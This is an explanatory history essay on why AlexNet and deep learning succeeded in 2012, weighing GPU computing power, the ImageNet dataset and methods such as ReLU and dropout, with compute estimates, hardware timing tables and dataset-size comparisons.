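# Why deep learning succeeded in 2012: GPU computing, ImageNet and new algorithms as explanations of the timing

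## What happened in 2012 and how it has been explained

Deep learning is a method in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by people. It underlies most current systems that recognize images, transcribe speech or generate text. Accounts of its rise usually start in September 2012, when a program now called AlexNet won a yearly image-recognition contest with an error rate far below every other entrant's. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012).

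The core of their method dated from the 1980s, which raises the question of why it won in 2012 and not ten or twenty years earlier. The most common explanation is that cheap, fast processors and more than a million labeled images had become available. A rival explanation is that researchers had improved the method itself.

### The network and the contest

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for every possible label. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several. The weights determine what the network computes. They start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the network's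 output.

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for that search. The program runs a labeled image through the network and compares the output with the correct answer. It works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates, for each weight, how much a small change would raise or lower the error. Together, these values form the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with more images. Several researchers invented the procedure independently in the 1970s and 1980s, as Hinton recounts in his lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (2015).

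AlexNet is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner also responds to the same edge in the bottom right. Because all positions share the filters' weights, a CNN has far fewer weights to learn than a network of similar size in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below. This design assumes that the same patterns recur in different parts of an image and that nearby pixels depend on one another, which is mostly true of photographs.

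Large networks tend to overfit, matching the training images so closely that they do badly on new ones. The most direct remedy is more labeled images, but each extra image or weight requires more arithmetic. Manufacturers designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw video games, but it also suits this arithmetic because it performs the same operation on many numbers at once, which is most of what a neural network requires.

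The contest was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), which began in 2010. ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labeled photographs in about 22,000 categories. The contest used a subset with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 150,000 test images. A system's top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among its five guesses.

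In 2012 AlexNet, the Toronto entry, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry. That entry averaged several classifiers that all worked on numerical summaries of image features and learned no features of their own. Hinton's slides list the main competitors' error rates: 26.1% for the University of Tokyo, 26.9% for Oxford, 27.0% for a joint team from the French institute INRIA and Xerox, and 29.5% for Amsterdam. These four experienced groups, using refined versions of the prevailing approach, finished within three and a half points of one another, while AlexNet's error was more than ten points lower than the best of theirs.

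The 15.3% figure overstates what one network achieved, because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet release of 15 million images. In the 2017 reprint of the paper in *Communications of the ACM*, Krizhevsky and colleagues report that averaging five networks without this extra training gave 16.4%, the score in Hinton's slides, and that a single network reached 18.2%. Averaging and extra data therefore account for 2.9 points of the 10.9-point lead, and the single network accounts for the other eight. The runner-up had also averaged several models.

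Most of the group's experiments used the 2010 edition of the contest, the only one whose test labels the organizers had released. The network's top-5 error there was 17.0%. The 2010 winner had reached 28.2%, and the best result published since was 25.7%. On the same data, refining the older methods had cut the error by 2.5 points, and the CNN cut it by another 8.7.

The network has eight layers with learned weights. The first five are convolutional, and in the last three every neuron connects to every neuron of the layer before. It has 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, most of them in the last three layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, sold for gaming, with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so they put half the neurons on each, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and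 made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. The newer techniques in the design included the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simpler neuron function that speeds up training, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce overfitting.

### The case for computing power and data

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," the paper that introduced AlexNet, gave the first version of this explanation. It said that CNNs had required too much computation to apply on a large scale to high-resolution images, until GPUs and a carefully optimized program for convolution made it feasible. ImageNet had enough labeled examples to train such networks without severe overfitting. GPU memory and the time the researchers were willing to wait limited the network's size. They expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger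 datasets to become available."

Krizhevsky and colleagues based that remark on their own experiments, in which results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer. The forecast proved partly right. By 2015 the error rate of deep CNNs had fallen by a further factor of three, but in the reprint they credit the drop to better hardware, more hidden layers and "a host of technical advances." Because researchers did more than wait, the drop does not show how much waiting alone would have improved results.

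The reprint also has a new prologue and epilogue, which extend the explanation to the history of the field. Backpropagation had raised great hopes in the 1980s but then disappointed, especially in networks with many layers, where it should have done best. Many researchers concluded that learning a deep network from random initial weights was too hard. In the prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect and say that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation." In the epilogue, they narrow the claim. They call the labeled dataset built by Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators the "essential missing ingredient" and mention better hardware only among the reasons for the gains that followed, up to 2015. The two passages are compatible if the first describes what the 1980s lacked and the second what the field still lacked shortly before 2012, but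 quoting only one of them would give a different account of the timing.

In the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* of the standard textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville write that the core ideas have changed little since the 1980s, with the same backpropagation algorithm and approaches to gradient descent still in use. They attribute most of the improvement in neural networks between 1986 and 2015 to larger datasets, which made it easier to generalize to new examples, and to more powerful computers and better software, which allowed much larger networks.

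Goodfellow and colleagues also credit "a small number of algorithmic changes" with a noticeable effect, and they single out two. The first was replacing mean squared error with cross-entropy as the measure of error in training. Mean squared error made learning slow whenever an output neuron was near the end of its range, and cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct answer, largely removed the problem. The second was replacing S-shaped neuron functions with ReLUs and their relatives. Both changes affect how well gradient descent works in a network of a given size, so Goodfellow and colleagues can call the core ideas unchanged and still say that these two changes greatly improved performance.

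Their ranking is the judgment of three well-placed specialists, who do not measure how much each factor contributed to the improvement. It also covers almost thirty years, and a factor can dominate over that period without explaining why the breakthrough came in one particular year. They count "better software infrastructure" as part of computing power, though it could also be counted as method. For example, anyone could buy the GPUs that Krizhevsky used, but somebody had to work out how to train CNNs on them efficiently, as he did with his convolution program.

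### How Hinton's diagnosis changed

Hinton had worked on backpropagation since the early 1980s and supervised the AlexNet project, so his view of what had gone wrong carries particular weight, though it changed over time.

In a 2012 lecture for his online course, Hinton said that the popular explanation for the decline of neural networks in the 1990s was largely wrong. According to that explanation, backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers, except in CNNs, while support vector machines, a rival method with a more developed theory, needed less expertise and gave repeatable results. Hinton said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labeled datasets hundreds of times too small. He added that the initial weights were typically too small, so the gradient shrank as it passed back through the layers and the early layers learned almost nothing.

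Hinton used a bet from 1995 to argue that the obstacle had always been practical, a lack of computing power and data, and that the missing theory had not held up progress. Larry Jackel, who headed a research department at Bell Labs, bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005, and both men lost.

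In his 2015 slides, Hinton returns to the subject and asks what was actually wrong with backpropagation in 1986. He now gives four reasons, with equal weight on each.

| Obstacle | Lecture, 2012 | Slides, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Thousands of times too slow | Millions of times too slow |
| Labeled datasets | Hundreds of times too small | Thousands of times too small |
| Initial weights | An additional problem: typically too small | One of four reasons |
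| Neuron function | Absent | One of four reasons: the wrong type of non-linearity |

The shortfall in computing grew a thousandfold between the two versions, and the shortfall in data tenfold. Part of this may come from the dates, since the lecture is about the 1990s and the slides are about 1986. If computers doubled in speed every two years, twelve years would account for a factor of 64 out of the thousand, leaving a factor of about 16 unexplained. Hinton doesn't derive any of these numbers, so they are best read as a teacher's way of conveying "far too little," and it would be a mistake to calculate with them.

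The change in the lower half of the table matters more. Two of the four reasons are now faults of method, which could have been fixed without new hardware. A researcher in 1986 could have changed the starting weights or the neuron function with a few lines of code, if anyone had known which to choose. But Hinton's list gives no reason to think that these two fixes would have been enough on machines a million times too slow. On the same slide, he praises Jeff Dean of Google, who had bet on computation and built the infrastructure for training big networks on lots of data, and says that Dean is beginning to look right.

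An older diagnosis, given earlier in the same slides, was that backpropagation required labeled data when almost all data is unlabeled, was very slow in networks with several hidden layers, and could get stuck in solutions far from the best. This was the reasoning behind unsupervised pre-training, the technique that revived interest in deep networks from 2006. It sets a network's initial weights by training on unlabeled data, one layer at a time, before backpropagation starts. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, researchers widely believed between 2006 and 2012 that ordinary networks would perform poorly without this kind of help. The Toronto group left unsupervised pre-training out of AlexNet to keep the experiments simple, although they expected that it would have helped. By 2015 Hinton had concluded that pre-training was not necessary for the optimization to work and was mainly useful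 when labels were scarce for the size of the network.

Hinton's testimony is therefore well informed, and he revised it repeatedly to reflect what had since worked. In every version he cites the shortage of computing power and labeled data, but the faults he finds in the methods vary.

### The case for methods

Much of the evidence for the rival explanation also comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. They quote a 2009 study by Kevin Jarrett and others, which compared several design choices for image-recognition networks and found that a rectifying neuron function was "the single most important factor" in improving performance. On small datasets, networks with rectification and random hidden-layer weights even did better than networks with learned weights and no rectification. This suggests that resources were not the only thing missing. The result does not transfer directly to AlexNet, however.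 Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that the main concern on the small dataset Jarrett's group used was overfitting, whereas they valued the ReLU because it let a network fit a very large training set sooner.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ranked the ReLU as the most important unusual feature of their architecture, ahead of the use of two GPUs. Their CNNs trained several times faster with it, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with networks of this size using traditional activation functions. They considered methods against overfitting no less important. The network overfitted substantially without dropout, and they would have had to use a much smaller one if they had not trained on randomly shifted and mirrored crops of each image.

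These statements blur the line between the two explanations. A neuron function that cuts training time several times over has the same effect as a processor several times as fast. Dropout and the shifted crops partly substitute for additional labeled images, though dropout requires more computation because it roughly doubles the number of training steps. Someone who credits resources and someone who credits methods may thus be describing the same gain, and disagreeing only about how far one can replace the other. They might disagree, for example, about whether a better method would have made up for the slower chips and smaller datasets of 2005, or whether the faster chips of 2015 could have made up for the neuron functions of 1990.

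Available resources also influenced which methods researchers chose. Fukushima had used rectification in neural networks as early as 1975, but S-shaped functions displaced it in the 1980s. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this was because S-shaped functions perform better in very small networks. If so, the small machines of that decade led researchers to prefer a function that would work badly once machines grew. They add that people still avoided rectified linear units (ReLUs) into the early 2000s because of a "somewhat superstitious belief" that a neuron function must not have a sharp corner. Slow hardware may therefore explain the original choice, but it hardly explains why that choice lasted so long.

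### Necessary, sufficient and last to arrive

Part of the dispute arises because "cause" can mean different things. Suppose a cook making soup has had the pot for years, got a new stove last month, and receives the vegetables at six, so dinner is at seven. The pot, stove and vegetables were all necessary, though none was sufficient alone. But dinner was at seven rather than five because the vegetables arrived last. If they had come at noon and the stove at six, the stove's arrival would have determined the time of dinner, even with the same recipe.

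Each sense requires different evidence. Researchers can test whether an ingredient of AlexNet was necessary by removing it, retraining the network and checking the score. They can test whether it was sufficient by adding it to an older system and changing nothing else. Working out which ingredient arrived last requires knowing when each became available, at what price, and whether anybody could have used it before the others were available.

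Hinton's four reasons identify what deep learning needed but lacked in 1986, without giving the order in which the missing things arrived. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville estimate how much each ingredient contributed over three decades, but the largest contributor could have been in place for years before the breakthrough. Only the epilogue of the reprint, with its "essential missing ingredient," reads naturally as a claim about what came last.

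The contest's history casts doubt on the claim that the dataset was the last thing missing. The organizers published 1.2 million labeled training images in 2010, and that year's winner combined older kinds of models and had an error rate of 28.2%. The claim doesn't explain the two years that followed. Going by dates, dropout is a better candidate, since Krizhevsky and colleagues call it recently introduced and cite a 2012 manuscript for it. But its timing doesn't show that it was necessary. A single network beat the runner-up by eight percentage points, so AlexNet could have lost a good deal of accuracy and still won.

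The last thing missing may also have been the attempt itself. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that at about the time of the contest, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers assumed that a network could never learn to classify objects in natural images from labeled examples alone. Krizhevsky and colleagues call the change of mind that followed "overdue," which implies that the means had been available for some time but few people thought them worth using.

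## Computing power: what GPUs made affordable

Of AlexNet's ingredients, computing power is the easiest to date. The multiplications and additions in a training run can be counted, and several research groups measured how fast older machines could do them. Dividing the count by the speed gives the time the same run would have taken in 2009, 2005 or the late 1990s.

### Why convolution suits a graphics chip

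The first layer of AlexNet has 96 filters. Each filter covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, so it has 363 weights. The network applies each filter at 3,025 positions across the image, which gives 290,400 outputs in total. Each output takes 363 multiplications and about as many additions, so the layer needs roughly 105 million multiply-add pairs per image. No output in the layer depends on any other, so a machine with enough processors could calculate all of them at the same time.

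Convolution also moves little data between the processor and its memory, because it reuses each weight many times. Krizhevsky's program ran 128 images through the network before each time it adjusted the weights. Over those 128 images, it used each weight in the first layer 387,200 times (3,025 positions per image) and each weight in the last three layers only 128 times, once per image. The last three layers hold most of the weights but account for less than a tenth of the arithmetic.

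A central processing unit (CPU) has a few fast cores, and much of its area goes to caches and other circuits that keep those cores busy. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler, slower cores. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a core that runs four times as fast uses about sixteen times the power, so the same power can run sixteen slow cores, which together do four times the work of the fast one. This advantage depends on splitting the work into many parts. Wen-Mei Hwu, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says in *Communications of the ACM* that a GPU is not especially fast at a single task but does very well with a large number of independent ones. In the same article, Kurt Keutzer of Berkeley points to the GPU's faster connection to its memory, since many deep learning programs spend much of their time fetching data.

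Researchers tried to build special chips for neural networks throughout the 1990s, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists many attempts. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning usually "ends up in disaster" because it was expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of the three had been through several such projects. GPUs were cheaper because they were sold in the huge, competitive video game market. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and newer, faster cards ran the same programs.

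### Counting AlexNet's operations

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways in *AI and Compute* (2018).

The first way is to count. One image on its way forward through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, and each of these is two operations. Training also sends the error back through the layers. That takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because the program has to calculate how the error depends on each weight and also how it depends on the outputs of the layer below. The two passes together therefore cost three times the forward pass. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them, the sum is

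1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

OpenAI gives the result as 4.7 × 10^17, presumably because 0.75 is a rounded figure.

The second way uses only the hardware and the training time. Each GTX 580 card had a theoretical speed of 1.58 TFLOP/s, or 1.58 trillion operations a second, and a program reaches only part of the theoretical speed. OpenAI assumed 33%, from its own experience:

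2 × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

The two results are 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They agree more closely than one should expect, since OpenAI warns that the second method can easily be off by a factor of two. The operation count doesn't depend on an assumption about efficiency, so we can use it to check the 33% efficiency figure. To do 4.7 × 10^17 operations in five and a half days, the two cards together had to average about 1 TFLOP/s, or 31% of their theoretical speed.

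These calculations cover one network, and the contest entry averaged seven. But a single network would also have won, so about 5 × 10^17 FLOP is the right amount for judging when AlexNet became possible. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems, and its trend line for 1952 to 2010 ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. AlexNet used more than 2,000 times as much. A processor that does a billion operations a second needs a little over two days for 2 × 10^14, which suggests that researchers had been choosing networks that one ordinary computer could train in a few days.

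### From pixel shaders to CUDA

In 2005 a GPU could do little except draw triangles, so Steinkraus and colleagues had to represent their neural network as images. They stored the weights as color values in rectangles of pixels and wrote pixel shaders, small programs that calculate the color of each pixel. A shader could not pass its result to a neighboring pixel, so even adding up a row of products took a series of drawing steps.

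They trained a network with two layers of weights on handwritten digits. With 1,000 hidden neurons, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra was 3.3 times as fast as their plain program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Intel's optimized mathematics library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the GPU's advantage to 1.5 times. With 200 hidden neurons, the CPU using the library was faster than the GPU. A competing card from ATI ran seven times as fast as the plain program, but it calculated with 24-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Training makes many tiny weight changes that need the extra digits, and the network's error rate was about twice as high.

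Chellapilla, Puri and Simard extended the work to CNNs a year later in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). They turned each convolution into a multiplication of two large matrices, which existing libraries could already do quickly. This made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU. Their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, so the graphics card was again only modestly ahead of a well-programmed CPU.

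Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). CUDA let programmers write GPU programs in a language much like C, so they no longer had to express their computations as graphics operations. It also let neighboring threads share a small, fast memory on the chip, so a CNN program could load a piece of an image once and apply many filters to it.

Reported speed-ups grew quickly. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported that a GPU trained large deep belief networks, the kind used in unsupervised pre-training, up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. They reported a speed-up of 5 to 15 times for sparse coding, another way of learning features from unlabeled data. That April, Krizhevsky's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (2009) described a small CNN whose convolutions, which took up 90% of the training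 time, ran 125 to 150 times as fast as on an Intel Core 2 Duo. Krizhevsky had found no other CUDA program for general two-dimensional convolution, though he had heard from Yann LeCun that students at UC Irvine claimed a 100-fold speed-up. In December, Scherer and Behnke's *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009) reported speed-ups of 95 to 115 times. One of their largest networks took 34 milliseconds per training image on the GPU and 3.75 seconds on the CPU.

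In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) more cautiously put the gain from GPUs at 5 to 15 times at first and more than 35 times by 2012. They write that the switch to GPUs appears to have been the turning point for deep learning. The figure of 5 to 15 times matches the Stanford group's result for sparse coding, so it probably understates the gain that early programs achieved for deep networks.

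Much of the spread between 1.5 and 150 comes from the choice of CPU program for the comparison. Scherer and Behnke compared their GPU with a program that used one core of a four-core processor. Using all four cores, together with instructions that handle four numbers at once, could in theory have made the CPU sixteen times as fast and cut their factor of about 100 to six or seven. Programs don't achieve that full gain in practice, but the single-core comparison still overstates the GPU's advantage. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008) report that their GPU program for classifying with support vector machines was 81 to 138 times as fast as the standard CPU software but only 5 to 24 times as fast as a CPU version they had written themselves.

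If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, they take about ten years to become 35 times faster and between five and six years to become seven times faster. At that rate, a laboratory using only CPUs would have matched AlexNet's training run sometime between 2017 and 2022.

GPUs also sped up the training of support vector machines, the main rival of neural networks. Catanzaro and colleagues trained them 9 to 35 times as fast on a GPU, although Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled the method out for GPUs three years earlier because of its heavy use of memory. GPUs can therefore explain why CNNs overtook support vector machines only if CNNs also gained more accuracy from each additional unit of computation than support vector machines did.

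### The same run on older machines

The actual speeds of several older machines can be estimated from published timings. Steinkraus and colleagues' plain program trained on 89 digit images a second, at about 4.7 million operations each, or 0.4 billion operations a second (0.4 GFLOP/s). Krizhevsky's 2009 program applied 64 filters to 128 small images in 13.2 milliseconds. That took 3.2 billion operations, so his card sustained about 240 GFLOP/s. The Core 2 Duo ran at one 125th of that speed, or about 2 GFLOP/s. For two other cards, the estimate below assumes a third of the theoretical speed, as OpenAI did. The theoretical speed was 346 GFLOP/s for the GeForce 8800 GTX, one of the first cards to support CUDA, and 1,063 GFLOP/s for the GTX 285 that Scherer and Behnke used.

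| Machine | Year | Sustained speed (GFLOP/s) | Time for 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4, plain program | 2005 | 0.4 | 35 years |
| Pentium 4, Intel's library | 2005 | 0.9 | 16 years |
| GeForce 6800 Ultra | 2005 | 1.4 | 11 years |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2007 | about 115 | 7 weeks |
| Core 2 Duo | 2009 | 2 | 7 to 8 years |
| Krizhevsky's GPU | 2009 | 240 to 300 | about 3 weeks |
| GTX 285 | 2009 | about 350 | about 16 days |
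| Two GTX 580s | 2012 | about 1,000 | 5.5 days |

The figures for 2005 somewhat understate what the older chips could do. The digit network had no convolutions and changed its weights after every image, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for memory. A careful programmer could have run AlexNet's convolutions faster on the same Pentium. But even at four times the speed of Intel's library, one run would have taken four years, so the conclusion for 2005 stays the same.

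An estimate for the late 1990s requires extrapolation. If speeds doubled every two years, a desktop machine of 1998 was about eleven times slower than the Pentium 4 of 2005 and would have needed 180 to 400 years for the run, more than ten thousand times as long as Krizhevsky's two cards took. Hinton's remark that the computers of the 1990s were "thousands of times too slow" if anything understated the gap.

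The table shows a sharp drop between 2005 and 2007, when the time for a run on one graphics card fell from eleven years to seven weeks. Faster chips explain only part of this drop. Steinkraus and colleagues noted that their results fell well below the advertised performance because neither Nvidia nor ATI had published how the memory on their cards worked. CUDA removed much of that obstacle. Prices hardly changed. The GTX 580 sold for about $500 at its release, which was the top of the range that Steinkraus and colleagues gave for a high-end card in 2005.

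### Memory, trial runs and the size of the network

Memory limited AlexNet at least as much as speed did. Backpropagation reuses the output of every neuron from the forward pass, so the GPU has to store these outputs for all the images in the current batch, along with the network's weights. According to the Toronto group's 2012 slides, also titled *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the program used about 2 GB of memory on each of the two GPUs.

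The GTX 285 of 2009 had 1 GB of memory. Scherer and Behnke could process only a few dozen images at a time on it, and they merged two steps of the usual CNN design into one because this cut the memory for each set of filter outputs to a quarter. AlexNet would have needed about four such cards. Splitting a network over several cards makes them exchange data constantly. The GTX 580 helped with this because two of them could read and write each other's memory directly, without going through the computer's main memory.

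*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* tests the benefit of a second GPU by comparing the two-GPU network with a smaller one trained on a single GPU, which had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The two-GPU network's top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, was 1.7 percentage points lower, and its top-5 error was 1.2 points lower. It also took slightly less time to train, since each GPU did roughly the work of the smaller network. The comparison slightly understates the effect of size, because the smaller network was more than half as big. Most of the weights are in the layers after the last convolutional layer, so the researchers kept that layer and the ones after it at full size to give the two networks about the same number of weights.

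The 1.2-point gain from the second GPU is small next to AlexNet's lead. On the 2010 test images, the one-GPU version would have had an error rate of about 18.2%, still more than seven points better than the best published rival. The record thus did not depend on the second GPU, and a laboratory with somewhat weaker hardware could also have set it. But this comparison covers only about a twofold difference in computation, so it can't show how much of the lead would have remained with a tenth or a hundredth as much.

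According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting AlexNet and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. In the paper, the group reports choosing several constants by trying them on held-out images. During each run, they also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, by hand whenever progress stopped.

At five and a half days per run, researchers can complete 66 consecutive runs in a year. With the GPU that Krizhevsky had in 2009 they could complete about 18, and with a GeForce 8800 GTX seven or eight. They can test some settings on smaller networks or fewer images, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, a method with this many settings requires many runs, so it becomes practical later than the date when a single run is first feasible. The ReLU also helped here by shortening every trial as well as the final run.

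### Why not a cluster of ordinary processors?

Large organizations had far more computing power than a graduate student. About 500 machines like the Core 2 Duo add up to 1 TFLOP/s, and the fastest supercomputer of the late 1990s sustained about that much. If AlexNet required only arithmetic, a national laboratory could have trained it about fifteen years earlier.

In 2012 Quoc Le and others at Google used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days to train a network with about a billion weights on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos. A year later Adam Coates and others at Stanford trained a network of about the same size in a few days on three machines, each with four GPUs. The comparison is approximate because the two networks were similar but not identical.

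The difficulty with clusters is communication between machines. Suppose each machine holds a full copy of AlexNet, processes its own share of the images and sends its proposed weight changes to the others after each batch. With 128 images in a batch, training takes about 844,000 batches. The changes to 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes, which an ordinary gigabit network needs almost two seconds to send. Sending them would take 19 days in total, however fast the processors were, while the whole run took five and a half days on two graphics cards.

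Engineers can reduce communication delays between machines by using larger batches, letting machines work with slightly outdated weights, as Google did, or buying faster networks. Coates's group connected its three machines with InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers, because ordinary Ethernet was too slow for a neural network split across machines. All of this takes money and specialist effort. Somebody would have had to approve it for a method that most vision researchers thought hopeless, and keep the cluster available for a year of trial runs.

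The existence of clusters therefore weakens the claim that AlexNet was impossible before GPUs. A rich organization that believed in the method could probably have trained something like it several years before 2012. GPUs let small groups try too. Two students and their adviser could do it without anyone's permission, using about $1,000 worth of graphics cards.

### When a small laboratory could have done it

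A reasonable standard for feasible training is hardware that costs a few thousand dollars, has enough memory for the network and finishes a run within a month. No machine from 2005 came close to meeting it. The GeForce 8800 GTX of 2007 would have taken slightly more than a month per run, and it had less memory than the cards of 2009.

By December 2009 at least one university group had enough computing power. Scherer and Behnke, at Bonn, show a photograph of two desktop machines with eight GPUs each. Each GPU had as many cores as a GTX 285. If the GPUs were also as fast, one machine had more than twice the theoretical speed of Krizhevsky's two cards and about twice the memory that AlexNet used. Scherer and Behnke planned to train large CNNs on high-resolution natural images, which they wrote had been impossible until then. But their program ran on a single GPU, and they left extending it to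 several for future work.

After the GTX 580 came out in late 2010, almost any research group and many private households could afford the hardware. Krizhevsky needed a year for trial runs, so a group that started at once could have had its result by the end of 2011. Krizhevsky already had a working CNN program for GPUs, but he began work on ImageNet only in 2011, after Sutskever persuaded him.

Sutskever later called the general-purpose GPU "a key enabler" of the success of neural networks. For a small group that is hard to dispute, since without GPUs each run would have taken years. The same numbers show why success was out of reach in 1998 and 2005, but not why it came in 2012 rather than 2010 or 2011. The organizers of the contest released their 1.2 million labeled images in 2010, after the Bonn machines of 2009 but before anyone could have had results from a GTX 580. Cheap hardware and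 a large labeled dataset arrived almost together, so the dates alone don't show which of the two had been holding the field back.

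## Labeled data: what ImageNet added

Before ImageNet, vision researchers mostly worked with tens of thousands of labeled images. A dataset a hundred times larger could not exist until somebody had found the pictures and paid people to label them, so, like a graphics card, it became available at a particular time.

### How Fei-Fei Li's group built the dataset

Li started ImageNet in 2007 as a new professor at Princeton. During her doctorate she had built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had checked the pictures herself over a few months. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which follows her memoir, she had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. She also knew of an estimate that the average person recognizes about 30,000 kinds of objects, and she wanted a dataset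 that covered all of them.

Li took the categories from WordNet, a database that organizes 140,000 words. She removed verbs, adjectives and nouns for intangible things, which left about 22,000 countable objects. Her group collected candidate pictures through Google's image search, and people then checked each one. She first planned to hire dozens of undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take them more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that had opened a couple of years earlier, cut this to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set, for a total of at least 42 million judgments.

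Understanding AI concludes that collecting enough images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. This is clearly true of ImageNet as a whole, but AlexNet's main training set was only about a twelfth of it. If the work grows in proportion to the number of images, Li's undergraduates could have labeled 1.2 million in about a year and a half. A well-funded group could have built a set of that size some years earlier, once web image search existed, but few people saw a reason to. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far," and when she submitted ImageNet to the main vision conference in 2009, the organizers gave it a poster and no talk.

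### Twelve million bits for sixty million weights

A label that picks one of 1,000 equally common categories carries log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits of information, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The labels on the 1.2 million training images therefore supply about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of AlexNet's 60 million weights. Many different settings of the weights can satisfy so few constraints, and most of them would do badly on new photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives this as the reason overfitting remained a serious problem even with ImageNet.

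The same calculation for other datasets shows how much worse the problem would have been without ImageNet. CIFAR-10, in the second row, is a set of small photographs in ten categories that researchers often used to test new methods.

| Training set | Images | Categories | Bits per label | Total bits | Bits per AlexNet weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 9,000 | 101 | 6.7 | 60,000 | 0.001 |
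| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 3.3 | 170,000 | 0.003 |
| ILSVRC | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 10 | 12 million | 0.2 |
| Full ImageNet, 2011 | 15 million | 22,000 | 14.4 | 216 million | 3.6 |

Yann LeCun's digit-reading network of 1998 had about 60,000 weights. The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images in ten categories, so its labels contain 200,000 bits of information, or more than three bits per weight. AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights, but its labels contained only about sixty times as much information, so it had much less labeled data for its size.

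This calculation is rough. A label carries ten bits only when the network gives every category the same probability. Once the network gives the correct category a probability of one half, the label adds one bit. The assumptions built into a CNN also make up for some of the missing data, which is partly why Krizhevsky and colleagues chose one.

### AlexNet with fewer images

The most direct test of the dataset's importance is to remove some of it. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) kept all 1,000 categories but limited the number of training images in each, and trained a close copy of AlexNet from scratch at every limit. To save time, they shortened training from nine and a half days to four, which lowered top-1 accuracy from 57.5% to 55.2% when the network trained on all the images.

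| Most images per category | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,300 (the full set) | 55.2% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% |
| 750 | 51.5% |
| 500 | 47.6% |
| 250 | 38.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

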